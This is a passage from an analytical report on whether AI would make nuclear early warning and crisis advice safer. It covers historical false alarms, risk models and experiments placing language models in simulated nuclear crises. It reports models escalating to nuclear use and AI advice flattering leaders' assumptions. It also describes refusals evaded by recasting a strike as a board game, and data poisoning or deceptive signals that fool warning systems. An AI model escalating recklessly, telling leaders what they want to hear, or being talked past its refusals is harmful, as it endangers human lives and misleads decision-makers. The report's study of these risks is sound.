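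| Minot warheads, 2007 | Airmen skipped checks | Ground crew in Louisiana, about 36 hours later | Electronic tracking of warheads |
| Hawaii alert, 2018 | Employee mistook a drill for an attack | Officials who checked with the military | Approval by a second person |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Officers departed from procedure | Nobody before launch | A lock that blocks launch during maintenance |

People caused five of these eight incidents, so there is a lot of human error to remove. But most of the remedies are simple and need no machine learning. After the NORAD alarms, the Air Force built a separate test site for $16 million and added checks to outgoing messages. GAO judged that both the test-data failure and the chip failure were preventable.

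Machine learning looks most useful for preventing false alarms like the 1979 radar alarm and the 1983 satellite alarm, in which equipment misread a real signal, but it would have to recognize debris or sunlight under conditions that its training data might not include. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, but that systems built on fixed rules often do badly in new situations. Better analysis of sensor data would not have prevented the faulty chip's errors, because the chip corrupted the messages after the computers had finished their analysis.

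In the American false alarms, officers caught the error by comparing the warning with a separate source. Strategic Air Command received some data directly from the satellites and radars as well as NORAD's processed version, so its staff could see that the two disagreed. An AI system that merged every feed into one assessment could remove that check, unless designers kept the raw data visible. Officers might also be slower to overrule a machine that was nearly always right, which experiments on automation bias could test.

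There is much less evidence about missed attacks, because there has been no real attack to miss. Hart and Goldwater praised how officers dismissed the false data in June 1980, but wondered whether they could have handled a real attack that began with the same kind of confusion.

### From alarms to a probability of war

Barrett and colleagues used the alarm counts to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false warning. They call this inadvertent war, although in the usual terms it is accidental. Their method, called a fault tree, works backward from the launch to the events that must happen first. In simplified form, the expected number of such launches per year is:

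λ = Σ (false alarms of one type per year × chance that they reach leaders × chance that leaders launch)

The sum covers each type of alarm in both calm periods and crises. If alarms arrive at random, the chance of at least one launch in a year is 1 − e^(−λ).

They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing uncertain inputs from ranges of plausible values. For example, they assumed that a crisis as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis would most likely occur once in 50 years and last between 13 and 30 days. In a crisis, an ordinary alarm could also become serious if officers failed to explain it before time ran out.

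The average estimate of the chance of war was 2 percent a year, with a median of 0.9 percent and a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. Over a decade, that range becomes 0.2 to 52 percent. If leaders would launch on a false alarm only during a crisis, the average falls to 1 percent a year and the range runs from 0.001 to 5 percent.

The estimated risk depends heavily on how leaders would respond to a serious warning. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues had one case, the 1995 rocket, in which leaders did not launch. They began by treating every probability of launch as equally likely and then updated on that case, which gives an average launch probability of one in three. That seems very high for a leader facing an unexpected warning in peacetime. If the true figure were one in a hundred, the risk from calm periods, which makes up half of the average risk, would shrink about thirtyfold.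 Barrett and colleagues put more weight on the ranges and trends than on specific values, and they acknowledge that the model leaves out many ways a war could start.

Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war would rule out only an annual risk above 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

In the model, halving the number of false alarms cuts the risk by slightly less than half, partly because fewer past alarms give less evidence that officers reliably stop them. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the extra time to decide would lower the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, without any AI.

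### Were these close calls?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways designers did not foresee and trouble spreads before anyone can step in. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The June 1980 alarms fit the theory well. NORAD sent the constant test messages to make the system more reliable, but a faulty chip turned them into false attack warnings. The search for the fault then caused another alarm.

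Other scholars of organizations reply that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have few accidents under similar pressures because of training, backups and a habit of learning from mistakes. Brown similarly told Carter in 1979 that the warning system corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980. Starting the bombers' engines was a precaution, and senior leaders would have had to approve many more steps before an attack. GAO was more concerned, telling Congress in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions."

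Researchers also disagree about the longer record. Tertrais (2017) argues in *On the brink* that people in charge of nuclear weapons have nearly always been careful and that the famous incidents came less close to nuclear war than is commonly believed. A 2014 Chatham House report credits luck and individuals who often disobeyed protocol with preventing nuclear war.

Petrov overruled a faulty machine, but it is much less clear that he prevented a war. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. However, Soviet forces relied mainly on absorbing an attack and retaliating afterward, and his superiors would probably have wanted confirmation from radar.

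The skeptics are probably right that most of these alarms were far from causing a launch. But most came in peacetime, and Sagan argues that the same errors could have gone worse during a confrontation with Moscow. The appendix by Barrett and colleagues describes one way this could happen. According to nuclear command expert Bruce Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already suggest that an attack was likely, so a single faulty sensor could be enough for a high-confidence warning. Officers might even count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. A good peacetime record is therefore weak evidence that a false alarm would be handled safely in a crisis, when it would be most dangerous.

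### Gaps in the record

The published counts are more than forty years old. NORAD stopped releasing false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s. By then, GAO had found that false events were still occurring despite the repairs. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from faulty equipment, though its spokesmen guessed that it might occur two or three times a year. The Soviet Union and Russia have no comparable public series, so Barrett and colleagues assume that the American figures apply there too. China, India and Pakistan are even harder to assess.

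The known incidents are also a skewed sample. Dramatic failures leak to newspapers or lead to inquiries, while a mistake stopped by a lock or software check goes unreported. The list may therefore make people look like better safeguards than machines. Also, if a false alarm had led to a large nuclear war, there might be nobody left to compile the statistics.

AI has no comparable record in nuclear warning, and building one would take a long time. Suppose a new system halved the rate of serious alarms from the six in seven years that the United States recorded. With so few alarms, random variation would make it take about 25 years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Minor alarms are common enough to study sooner, but their yearly number varied almost sixfold without any AI. A drop in minor alarms also would not prove that serious ones had become rarer, since one of the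 worst came from test software and another from a cheap chip.

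## Would AI give leaders more reliable warning and more time?

People who watch for missile attacks spend most of their effort on events that are not attacks. C4ISRNET, a defense news outlet, reports that US Space Force staff track thousands of potential missile incidents a month. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that American infrared satellites pick up about 1,200 false alarms for every real launch. Staff and software must weed out nearly all of these long before anyone alerts a general.

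Northrop Grumman, an American defense company, has developed machine-learning software that removes 80 percent of the false tracks. According to Agahi, it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. If the software keeps every real launch, it reduces the number of false tracks per real launch from 1,200 to 240. Northrop planned to have it in operation in 2025, but Agahi, writing in November 2026, still considered its success uncertain.

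### The case for AI in warning

Sorting tracks is the most concrete part of a broader argument that AI could make warning more reliable. Agahi writes that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones and could recognize a faulty sensor by its odd readings. It also doesn't get tired. With fewer false tracks to clear, officers could examine the rest more closely and would be less likely to miss a real attack. A rival who expects an attack to be detected has less hope of achieving surprise. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that better warning would therefore strengthen deterrence, provided that people still use their own judgment.

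Good warning might also calm a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a clearer view of a rival's forces could reassure leaders that no attack is coming, which would reduce the pressure to strike first.

Horowitz argues that if algorithms recognized a launch sooner, leaders could use the extra minutes to reason carefully instead of making a snap judgment. They might also discover in that time that the warning was false.

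This optimism is unusual among specialists. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) said that those who think AI strengthens strategic stability are by far the minority. But the Pentagon is already looking to buy AI for warning of attacks. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a notice from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, invites companies to offer software that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence into a single picture of space and missile threats.

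Warning systems also improve through ordinary upgrades. In September 2025 an American warning squadron accepted new data-processing software that, according to Space Operations Command, made missile warning faster and more accurate. The benefit of AI should be measured against systems with upgrades like this, not against those that produced the false alarms of 1980.

### Learning from attacks that never happened

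A machine-learning system needs examples to learn from. Satellites have recorded plenty of launches over decades of missile tests, space launches and conventional wars, but there are no examples of a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. That gap is a serious problem for software that has to judge whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war, and a modest one for software that only has to recognize a rocket lifting off.

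Engineers therefore have to rely partly on simulation. *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* (2022) describes the process for detectors in general. Engineers generate artificial measurements from a mathematical model of what a sensor would record with and without a target. They may also add artificial targets to recordings of real noise. They then have to decide what proportion of the training cases should contain a target. Nobody knows the right proportion, so a natural shortcut is to use half.

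Training on simulated data can work well. *Threat determination for radiation detection from the Remote Sensing Laboratory* (2019) describes two models that learned to identify radiation threats from simulated readings and performed well on real measurements. But the physics of radiation is well understood, while simulating a missile attack requires guesses about how many missiles an enemy would fire, from where, and with what decoys. Petrov's assumption that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles happened to help him recognize a false alarm in 1983, but a system trained on the same assumption might dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles.

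Because learned systems are brittle, a detector could pass every test its designers think of and still fail in a real attack. Conventional software can fail this way too. Horowitz and colleagues recount how eight American F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. SIPRI notes that people have to keep updating rule-based warning software to cover new situations. But they can at least read its rules and look for the missing one. With a learned system, they may not discover a gap until the system fails. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz writes that automated warning could in theory be faster and more reliable, but that it might also produce more false alarms.

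Predicting an attack before any missile leaves the ground would be even harder. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on which signs reliably precede a nuclear first strike. A state preparing to attack may look just like one that fears an attack and is getting ready to launch before its weapons are destroyed. An algorithm could flag unusual activity, but it would have no past cases from which to learn what the activity meant.

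The Soviet Union tried using a computer program called VRYAN to warn its leaders when only a Soviet first strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply reports that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results made those fears worse. Warning before launch could give leaders days instead of minutes, but it is also where AI has the least data to learn from.

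### Deceiving a warning system

Sunlight and space debris can fool a sensor by accident, but an enemy can study the system and fool it on purpose. In data poisoning, the enemy tampers with the examples from which the system learns. The finished system might then work normally except that it ignores a pattern the enemy knows about. An enemy could also leave the software alone and shape a signal that reaches the sensors so that the system misreads it. Horowitz and colleagues note that neural networks, the basis of most modern machine learning, can misread such signals with high confidence. They wrote in 2019 that training on deceptive examples helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. According to Geist and Lohn, AI researchers at one of the RAND workshops considered this weakness intrinsic to most learning methods.

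A state planning to strike first would want its attack to look harmless. A few minutes of doubt on the defender's side might give the attacker enough time to catch bombers on the ground or kill the leaders before they could order retaliation.

The motive for making a harmless event look like an attack is less obvious, since the deceiver might suffer the retaliation. But a third country or a terrorist group might want two of its enemies to fight each other. A rival might use repeated false alarms to weaken officers' trust in the system, so that they would hesitate over a real one, or might just want to see how the other side's forces respond.

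Deception on this scale would be difficult. The attacker could not rehearse against the real system, and might have to fool both heat-detecting satellites and radar within the same few minutes. It could not be sure the deception had worked until its missiles were in the air, so a cautious government would be very unlikely to risk its survival on it.

Some of the experts Geist and Lohn consulted thought that being able to make a rival's AI fail could even be stabilizing. That makes sense for AI that hunts for hidden missiles, because the missiles' owner can feel safer, but much less sense for AI that warns of attack, because a government may take a sudden failure as a sign that war has begun.

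### What an alarm is worth

Even if a warning system works as designed and nobody tampers with it, the value of an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. The figures in this example are illustrative.

Imagine 100,000 occasions on which the system might report an attack. The prior chance of attack, meaning the chance before anyone looks at the system, is 0.1 percent. The system detects 99 percent of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the occasions when there is no attack. There would then be 100 attacks, of which it would detect 99. Of the 99,900 harmless occasions, 999 would set off a false alarm. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

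P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9%

Now suppose AI cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent and still detects 99 percent of attacks. There would be about 100 false alarms and 99 true ones, so an alarm would mean about a 50 percent chance of attack.

The second system is clearly better, but it might not reduce mistaken launches. It produces a tenth as many false alarms, so mistaken launches fall only if the chance that leaders launch in response to each false alarm rises less than tenfold. If that chance rose in proportion to the probability that an alarm was real, it would be about 5.5 times as high, and mistaken launches would fall by about 45 percent.

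But a leader may instead launch only if an attack seems at least 40 percent likely. That leader would ignore every alarm from the old system and act on every alarm from the new one, so mistaken launches would rise from none to about 100. The better system would therefore increase the risk of accidental war even though the leader reasons correctly and does not suffer from automation bias, which would make matters worse. It would also reduce the risk of deliberate war, because the leader would now respond to 99 real attacks instead of ignoring them, giving a rival more reason not to attack.

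The reliability of an alarm depends as much on how likely an attack was beforehand as on the warning system. If the chance of attack is 0.1 percent a year, it is about 1 in 365,000 on any given day, and more than 99 percent of alarms from even the improved system would be false. In a grave crisis, the chance before any alarm might be 1 percent. An alarm would then mean a 50 percent chance of attack with the old system and about 91 percent with the new one.

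A confidence score, one of the features DIU has requested, can easily hide this problem. A detector trained on cases that were half attacks and half harmless could report a 99 percent chance that the first alarm in the example was real, when the true figure is 9 percent. In 1983 the Soviet warning system gave its alarm the highest level of confidence, while Petrov put the odds that it was real at about fifty-fifty. Horowitz and colleagues suggest displaying what the sensor measured, such as "flash", instead of an interpretation, such as "launch". Officers would need an extra moment to work out what the flash meant, but they would know that a launch had not been confirmed.

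Horowitz expects people to trust military AI too much at first, out of enthusiasm, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about as much as its performance warrants, as they gain experience with it. Too little trust can be harmful, because officers might disregard a system that had correctly identified a false alarm. Even so, he suggests that slightly too little trust could be a useful hedge in missile warning. The early period of too much trust would be the worst, particularly if a military had so much faith in its new system that it reduced the number of officers on watch.

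Governments would also set their systems differently. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry mainly about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more that they would miss a sudden disarming strike. China therefore has reason to accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. A state that is confident it could retaliate after being hit can wait, so missing an attack for a few minutes would do it less harm.

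### Two sensors with one mistake

During the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers guarded against error by comparing separate sources. The value of this check depends on whether the sources are independent, as a second illustrative example shows.

Suppose that a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm 1 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together in 1 percent of 1 percent of cases, or once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, such as a single AI model that processes both sets of data. The shared cause makes both wrong in 0.1 percent of cases. The remaining errors, 0.9 percent for each sensor, still coincide only by chance:

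P(both wrong) ≈ 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

Both sensors would then be wrong together about once in 900 cases, more than ten times as often as before, although neither has become less accurate. Better sensors would hardly help, because halving each sensor's independent errors would reduce the joint errors only to about once in 980 cases. A third sensor that fed into the same model would do little more.

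An unnoticed shared cause of errors would also make leaders too confident that a double alarm was real. If the prior probability of an attack were 0.1 percent and each sensor detected 99 percent of attacks, leaders who thought the errors were independent would conclude that a double alarm was about 91 percent likely to be real, when the correct figure would be about 48 percent.

Something similar happened in conventional intelligence in spring 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (nuclear-news, 2026), a story by CNN reporters, describes a report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked into the report more closely. They found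 that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Many people had read the report, but they were all relying on the same mistake. Officials had time to check it, which they might not have during a missile attack.

Militaries could avoid creating a shared cause of error by using separate AI models for the satellite and radar data and continuing to show officers both results along with the raw readings. DIU wants its software to show where each piece of information came from, which would make the results easier to check. But even separate models could make the same mistakes if engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks. AI might be safest as an additional check that can give officers reason to doubt an alarm but cannot confirm one by itself.

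### Where the minutes go

The table shows a possible timeline, in minutes, after Russia launches a land-based missile at the United States. The figures for each stage are rough illustrations, since the actual times would depend on where the missile came from and how quickly people responded.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What sets the pace | What AI might save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the rocket's heat | Cloud cover and how often the sensor scans | Seconds |
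| 1–3 | Officers make a first assessment | Computing and human judgment | About a minute |
| 3–12 | Officers wait for radar to confirm | The missile has to rise above the radar's horizon | Almost nothing |
| 12–17 | Officers brief the president | Phone calls and explanation | A minute or two |
| 17–23 | The president confers and decides | Whatever time is left | Nothing directly |
| 23–28 | The order goes out and missiles launch | Authentication and crew procedures | Seconds |
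| Just under 30 | The first warheads land | Physics | Nothing |

On this schedule the president has six minutes to decide. If AI cut the first assessment from two minutes to one, the president would gain no time, because everyone would still be waiting for the radar. Cutting the briefing from five minutes to three would give the president eight minutes. Faster computers would add very little time. DIU requires new data to appear on screen within five seconds and would prefer two, a difference of only three seconds.

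AI could save more time by making the first assessment reliable enough to act on. Officers could then start briefing the president at minute 3 without worrying that they were passing on one of many false tracks. The president would have fifteen minutes, from minute 8 to minute 23, and the radar would report partway through. This is probably the best version of the argument that AI gives leaders more time, but it works only if the president waits for the radar. Someone who has spent several minutes planning a response to an attack may find it hard to keep an open mind about whether the attack is real. If leaders came to trust the AI so much that they no longer waited, they would have more time to think but would lose the check that exposed earlier false alarms.

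A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, so each minute saved would matter more. Judging by Barrett and colleagues' model, distance would still matter more than software.

The deadline is also partly a choice, because a president has to decide before the warheads land only if the plan is to launch weapons that would otherwise be destroyed. In a 2019 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the retired American admiral James Winnefeld warned that the rush could cause a president to ignore a real attack or retaliate against a false one. He proposed an option to delay the response. If submarines at sea could retaliate the next day, waiting would give the president hours, while AI might save a few minutes.

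### Faster wars

Horowitz also explains how AI could leave leaders less time. His 2019 article "When Speed Kills" examined how autonomous weapons might affect deterrence. GovAI's summary of a talk on the same subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, lists faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices as the two features that concerned him.

Horowitz starts with conventional war, where militaries want AI partly so that they can act before an opponent has time to respond. A government facing such a military may fear that it could lose the war, or that its leaders could be killed, before it could make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt a policy of launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive, or give lower commanders advance permission to launch. Both policies make accidental war more likely. Horowitz stresses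 that governments would react to how fast they believed war had become, even if they were wrong.

There is some evidence that AI speeds up military operations. Agahi writes that the United States greatly reduced targeting time in the 2026 war with Iran by using AI to identify targets. But defeating a nuclear-armed state would still take time, because ships and ammunition have to reach the battlefield. Horowitz himself notes that nuclear war plans already account for the possibility of rapid conventional defeat, and that leaders generally dislike giving up control over escalation. He considers the danger greater where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because even a conventional attack could then threaten a state's ability to retaliate.

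The two arguments are compatible because they concern different periods. AI could give leaders a few more minutes after a missile launch and still make the preceding days of conventional fighting more frantic. The extra minutes are easier to predict because they depend on physics and known procedures. The effect on nuclear policy is more speculative but could be much larger, because a policy of launching on warning would last for years and apply to every false alarm in that time.

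Better warning could encourage a government to plan on launching its missiles before an attack lands. Geist and Lohn describe how Russia, worried that the United States might learn to track its mobile missiles, reinvested in large missiles in fixed silos. Those silos would probably not survive a first strike without a special defensive system, so Russia has a strong incentive to launch the missiles while an attack is still on its way. A government in this position needs excellent warning, and if AI appeared to provide it, planning to launch early would seem safer than it was.

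A state like India already has a low risk of a mistaken launch because it usually keeps its warheads and launchers apart. More accurate warning would do almost nothing to reduce that risk, and could increase it if India's leaders trusted the warning enough to keep missiles ready to fire.

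## Would AI advice lead to better or worse decisions in a crisis?

Once leaders believe an attack is coming or a war is going badly, they have to choose a response. AI could list the options, predict how the rival would react to each, or recommend one. Researchers have put language models in simulated nuclear crises and recorded their choices, so there is more direct evidence on this question than on missile warning. Much less is known about what leaders would do with the advice.

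### The case for an AI adviser

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation wants the Pentagon to build the forecasting model described earlier, which would give commanders the odds of each possible enemy response. For China, it would draw on profiles of individual leaders, the country's assumed goals, the forces on each side and how much each side has at stake. Commanders would treat its estimates as one input, and people would still make the decisions. Peters argues that if AI can predict an enemy's reaction better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

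In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, Leo Keay wants AI to map many ways a war could unfold, so that leaders can see where escalation tends to run out of control and where it stops. He thinks prediction is the wrong test of AI advice. He gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, made it weigh escalation against restraint, and ran it hundreds of times on scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these runs, the first nuclear strike tended to come when one side was about to lose a conventional campaign, well before its state was in danger of collapse. Most strikes were limited, and the wars usually ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining.

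Keay adds that exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold for nuclear use. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because he had already given the model lessons from war games and built insights from human exercises into his scenarios, so its output may partly repeat that material. He also gives no figures for how often each outcome occurred.

An AI adviser might also reduce groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts to preserve agreement. An official who argues against the president's favorite option may lose influence, a risk an AI doesn't face. Staff could tell it to make the best case against whatever the group was about to choose, or to describe the crisis as the rival's leaders would see it. This would help most in a crisis that lasted days, because a president with six minutes to respond to incoming missiles would have little time to consider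 alternatives.

### How advice could mislead

AI could also make groupthink worse. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that it may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis. A president who is sure that a rival is bluffing might ask for the best way to call the bluff. The software could answer well without mentioning that the rival might be serious, and the president would come away thinking that an independent analyst agreed. Whether AI challenged a group's assumptions or reinforced them would depend on how staff set it up and whether the leader wanted to hear objections.

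In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin (2026) argue that current AI systems could bring about a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Slovic and Lin (2020) had earlier argued that fast, intuitive reactions dominate human thinking and may be the worst way to make decisions about nuclear weapons. A leader with too much to read has little choice but to rely on these reactions.

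There is good evidence for the blind spots. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which several biases raised support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with punitive attitudes. One was psychic numbing, in which people's concern does not rise in proportion to the number of victims. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as expected American military deaths rose.

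But the people surveyed had no AI to advise them. The surveys found a bias that AI could amplify, but they didn't test whether it would. They could even support the case for an AI adviser, since software could keep reminding a president of the expected civilian deaths when he or she was starting to overlook them. Slovic (2026), in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, draws a more radical conclusion, treating a lower risk of nuclear use as a step toward abolishing the weapons.

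SIPRI is concerned that if a model recommends a strike and cannot show how it reached that recommendation, a leader cannot tell whether it missed a crucial detail. Software that only describes a situation can also push people toward escalation through its wording or layout. SIPRI's researchers borrow a distinction between puzzles, such as where a missile will land, and mysteries, such as how determined a rival is. AI is much better at puzzles than at mysteries, which are mostly what a leader needs help with in a nuclear crisis.

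Advice can also mislead by leaving options out. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found a mild example in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which tested eight language models with multiple-choice questions. They repeated some questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control, where the original question allowed only cooperation or refusal, the models rejected the original options in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A short list drawn up in a hurry, by people or by software, could leave out a compromise that would have ended the crisis.

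### Language models as leaders

In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a simulated world where countries could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, but they chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones and rarely launched nuclear strikes. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options. SIPRI attributes a comparison between models and humans to Rivera and colleagues, apparently by mistake.

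In the best-known recent experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

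At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Claude used them in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. After a tactical nuclear strike, the other side de-escalated only 18 percent of the time.

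GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often in games with a deadline. It used them every time in those games and won 75 percent of them, whereas without a deadline it used them only one time in six and lost every game against another model. Payne suggests that training to avoid harmful answers had given the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

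Payne's games also partly test Peters's idea that AI could predict a rival's reactions. In games without deadlines, the models predicted each other fairly well. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale where nuclear threats start at 125, tactical nuclear strikes at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. Under deadlines, the forecasts failed at the most important moments. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 repeatedly failed to carry out its threats, and predicted a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign instead. A model of China's leaders would have to learn from decades in which they never used nuclear weapons, so it could easily make the same mistake.

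### What the 95 percent means

The 95 percent figure spread widely. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) reports it in its first paragraph, and Peters cites it in his essay when explaining why computers should not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The figure is accurate but easy to read too much into.

One reason is an accident rule that Payne added to simulate the confusion of war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the details. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, which included threats, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The 46 accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme action short of all-out war. Payne discloses this, but his totals for each model include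 the accidents, so some of the tactical strikes may have been accidental too.

The scoring may also have encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, including those that reached all-out nuclear war, so a model could win by destroying its opponent. Some prompts added pressure to act. In one scenario, the prompt for the leader of a rising power included the line "this opportunity may not come again," which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage.

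The figure also counts a whole game as nuclear if either side used a nuclear weapon even once. An average game had about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried the same independent chance p of nuclear use, then:

P(at least one nuclear strike in a game) = 1 − (1 − p)³¹

A value of p of just 9 percent would produce a nuclear strike in about 95 percent of games. Real decisions in a game are not independent, but the calculation shows that models could turn down nuclear use nine times out of ten and still produce Payne's headline result. Even a low rate per decision is not very comforting, because a p of 2 percent would still produce a nuclear strike in about 47 percent of games.

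### One model, four answers

Jensen and colleagues, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found that AI models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of their answers to crisis scenarios. Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. The researchers wrote 76 scenarios, each with a real nuclear-armed state making the decision. The models had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers collected about 380,000 answers across their whole benchmark, which also covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

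The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the crisis scenarios a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent of cases, the same model picked both nuclear and non-nuclear options. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. That difference may be partly reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

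An official who asked such a model once would get a single confident answer and no hint that asking again might have produced a different one. Asking fifty times would reveal that the answers vary, which shows that the model's recommendation has no firm basis. This is a good reason to use models before a crisis, when staff have time to rerun them and argue about the results, and to be wary of asking for a recommendation during one.

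*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game. The rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Four of the nine models launched more than 80 percent of the time in every version of the test, even when their side was already certain to win.

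Other models gave different answers depending on the language of the prompt. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 percent. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these recent experiments, so its results are easy to compare.

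| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Crisis game without a deadline | 1 time in 6 |
| Crisis game with a deadline | Every time |
| Board game in English against a rival that cannot retaliate | Every time |
| Multiple-choice questions about crises | Less than 2 percent of answers |

Someone could cite one row to argue that GPT-5.2 is reckless and another to argue that it is cautious. The experiments differ in what counts as winning, whether the other side can retaliate, and how many chances the model has to escalate. We can't predict from any of these results how GPT-5.2, or especially a newer model, would advise a real government.

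### Stakes, and the missing human players

Payne thinks models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted in Tech Newsday, suggests the problem may be more basic, because models may not understand stakes as people do.

Touchent's results complicate this a little. In 30 English runs in which Claude Sonnet was already winning, it used moral language in 13 and launched in only one of those, compared with 11 of the other 17. So the model could mention human suffering without being prompted, but often didn't. Mentioning it doesn't prove that the model understood it, since the model may have written its reasoning to suit a choice it was going to make anyway.

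Games may also make models look less cautious than they are. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. Such refusals are a form of restraint, but an unreliable one if an official can get around them by rewording the question.

Human players also know that nobody will die in a war game. Cerf (2023) reports that senior leaders in war games involving weapons of mass destruction showed an alarming tendency to launch catastrophic attacks. Payne calls his models' use of nuclear weapons remarkably high by historical standards. It would be fairer to compare the models with people playing the same game under the same rules, but he had no human players. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers to compare with their models' answers. Without human results, it is impossible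 to say whether taking a model's advice would make a leader more or less aggressive.

These simulations show that a deadline, a change of language or a second attempt can change a model's advice on nuclear weapons. Anyone considering buying such a system should want to know about these faults, but the simulations cannot be used to estimate how likely AI advice is to lead to war.

### Would leaders follow the advice?

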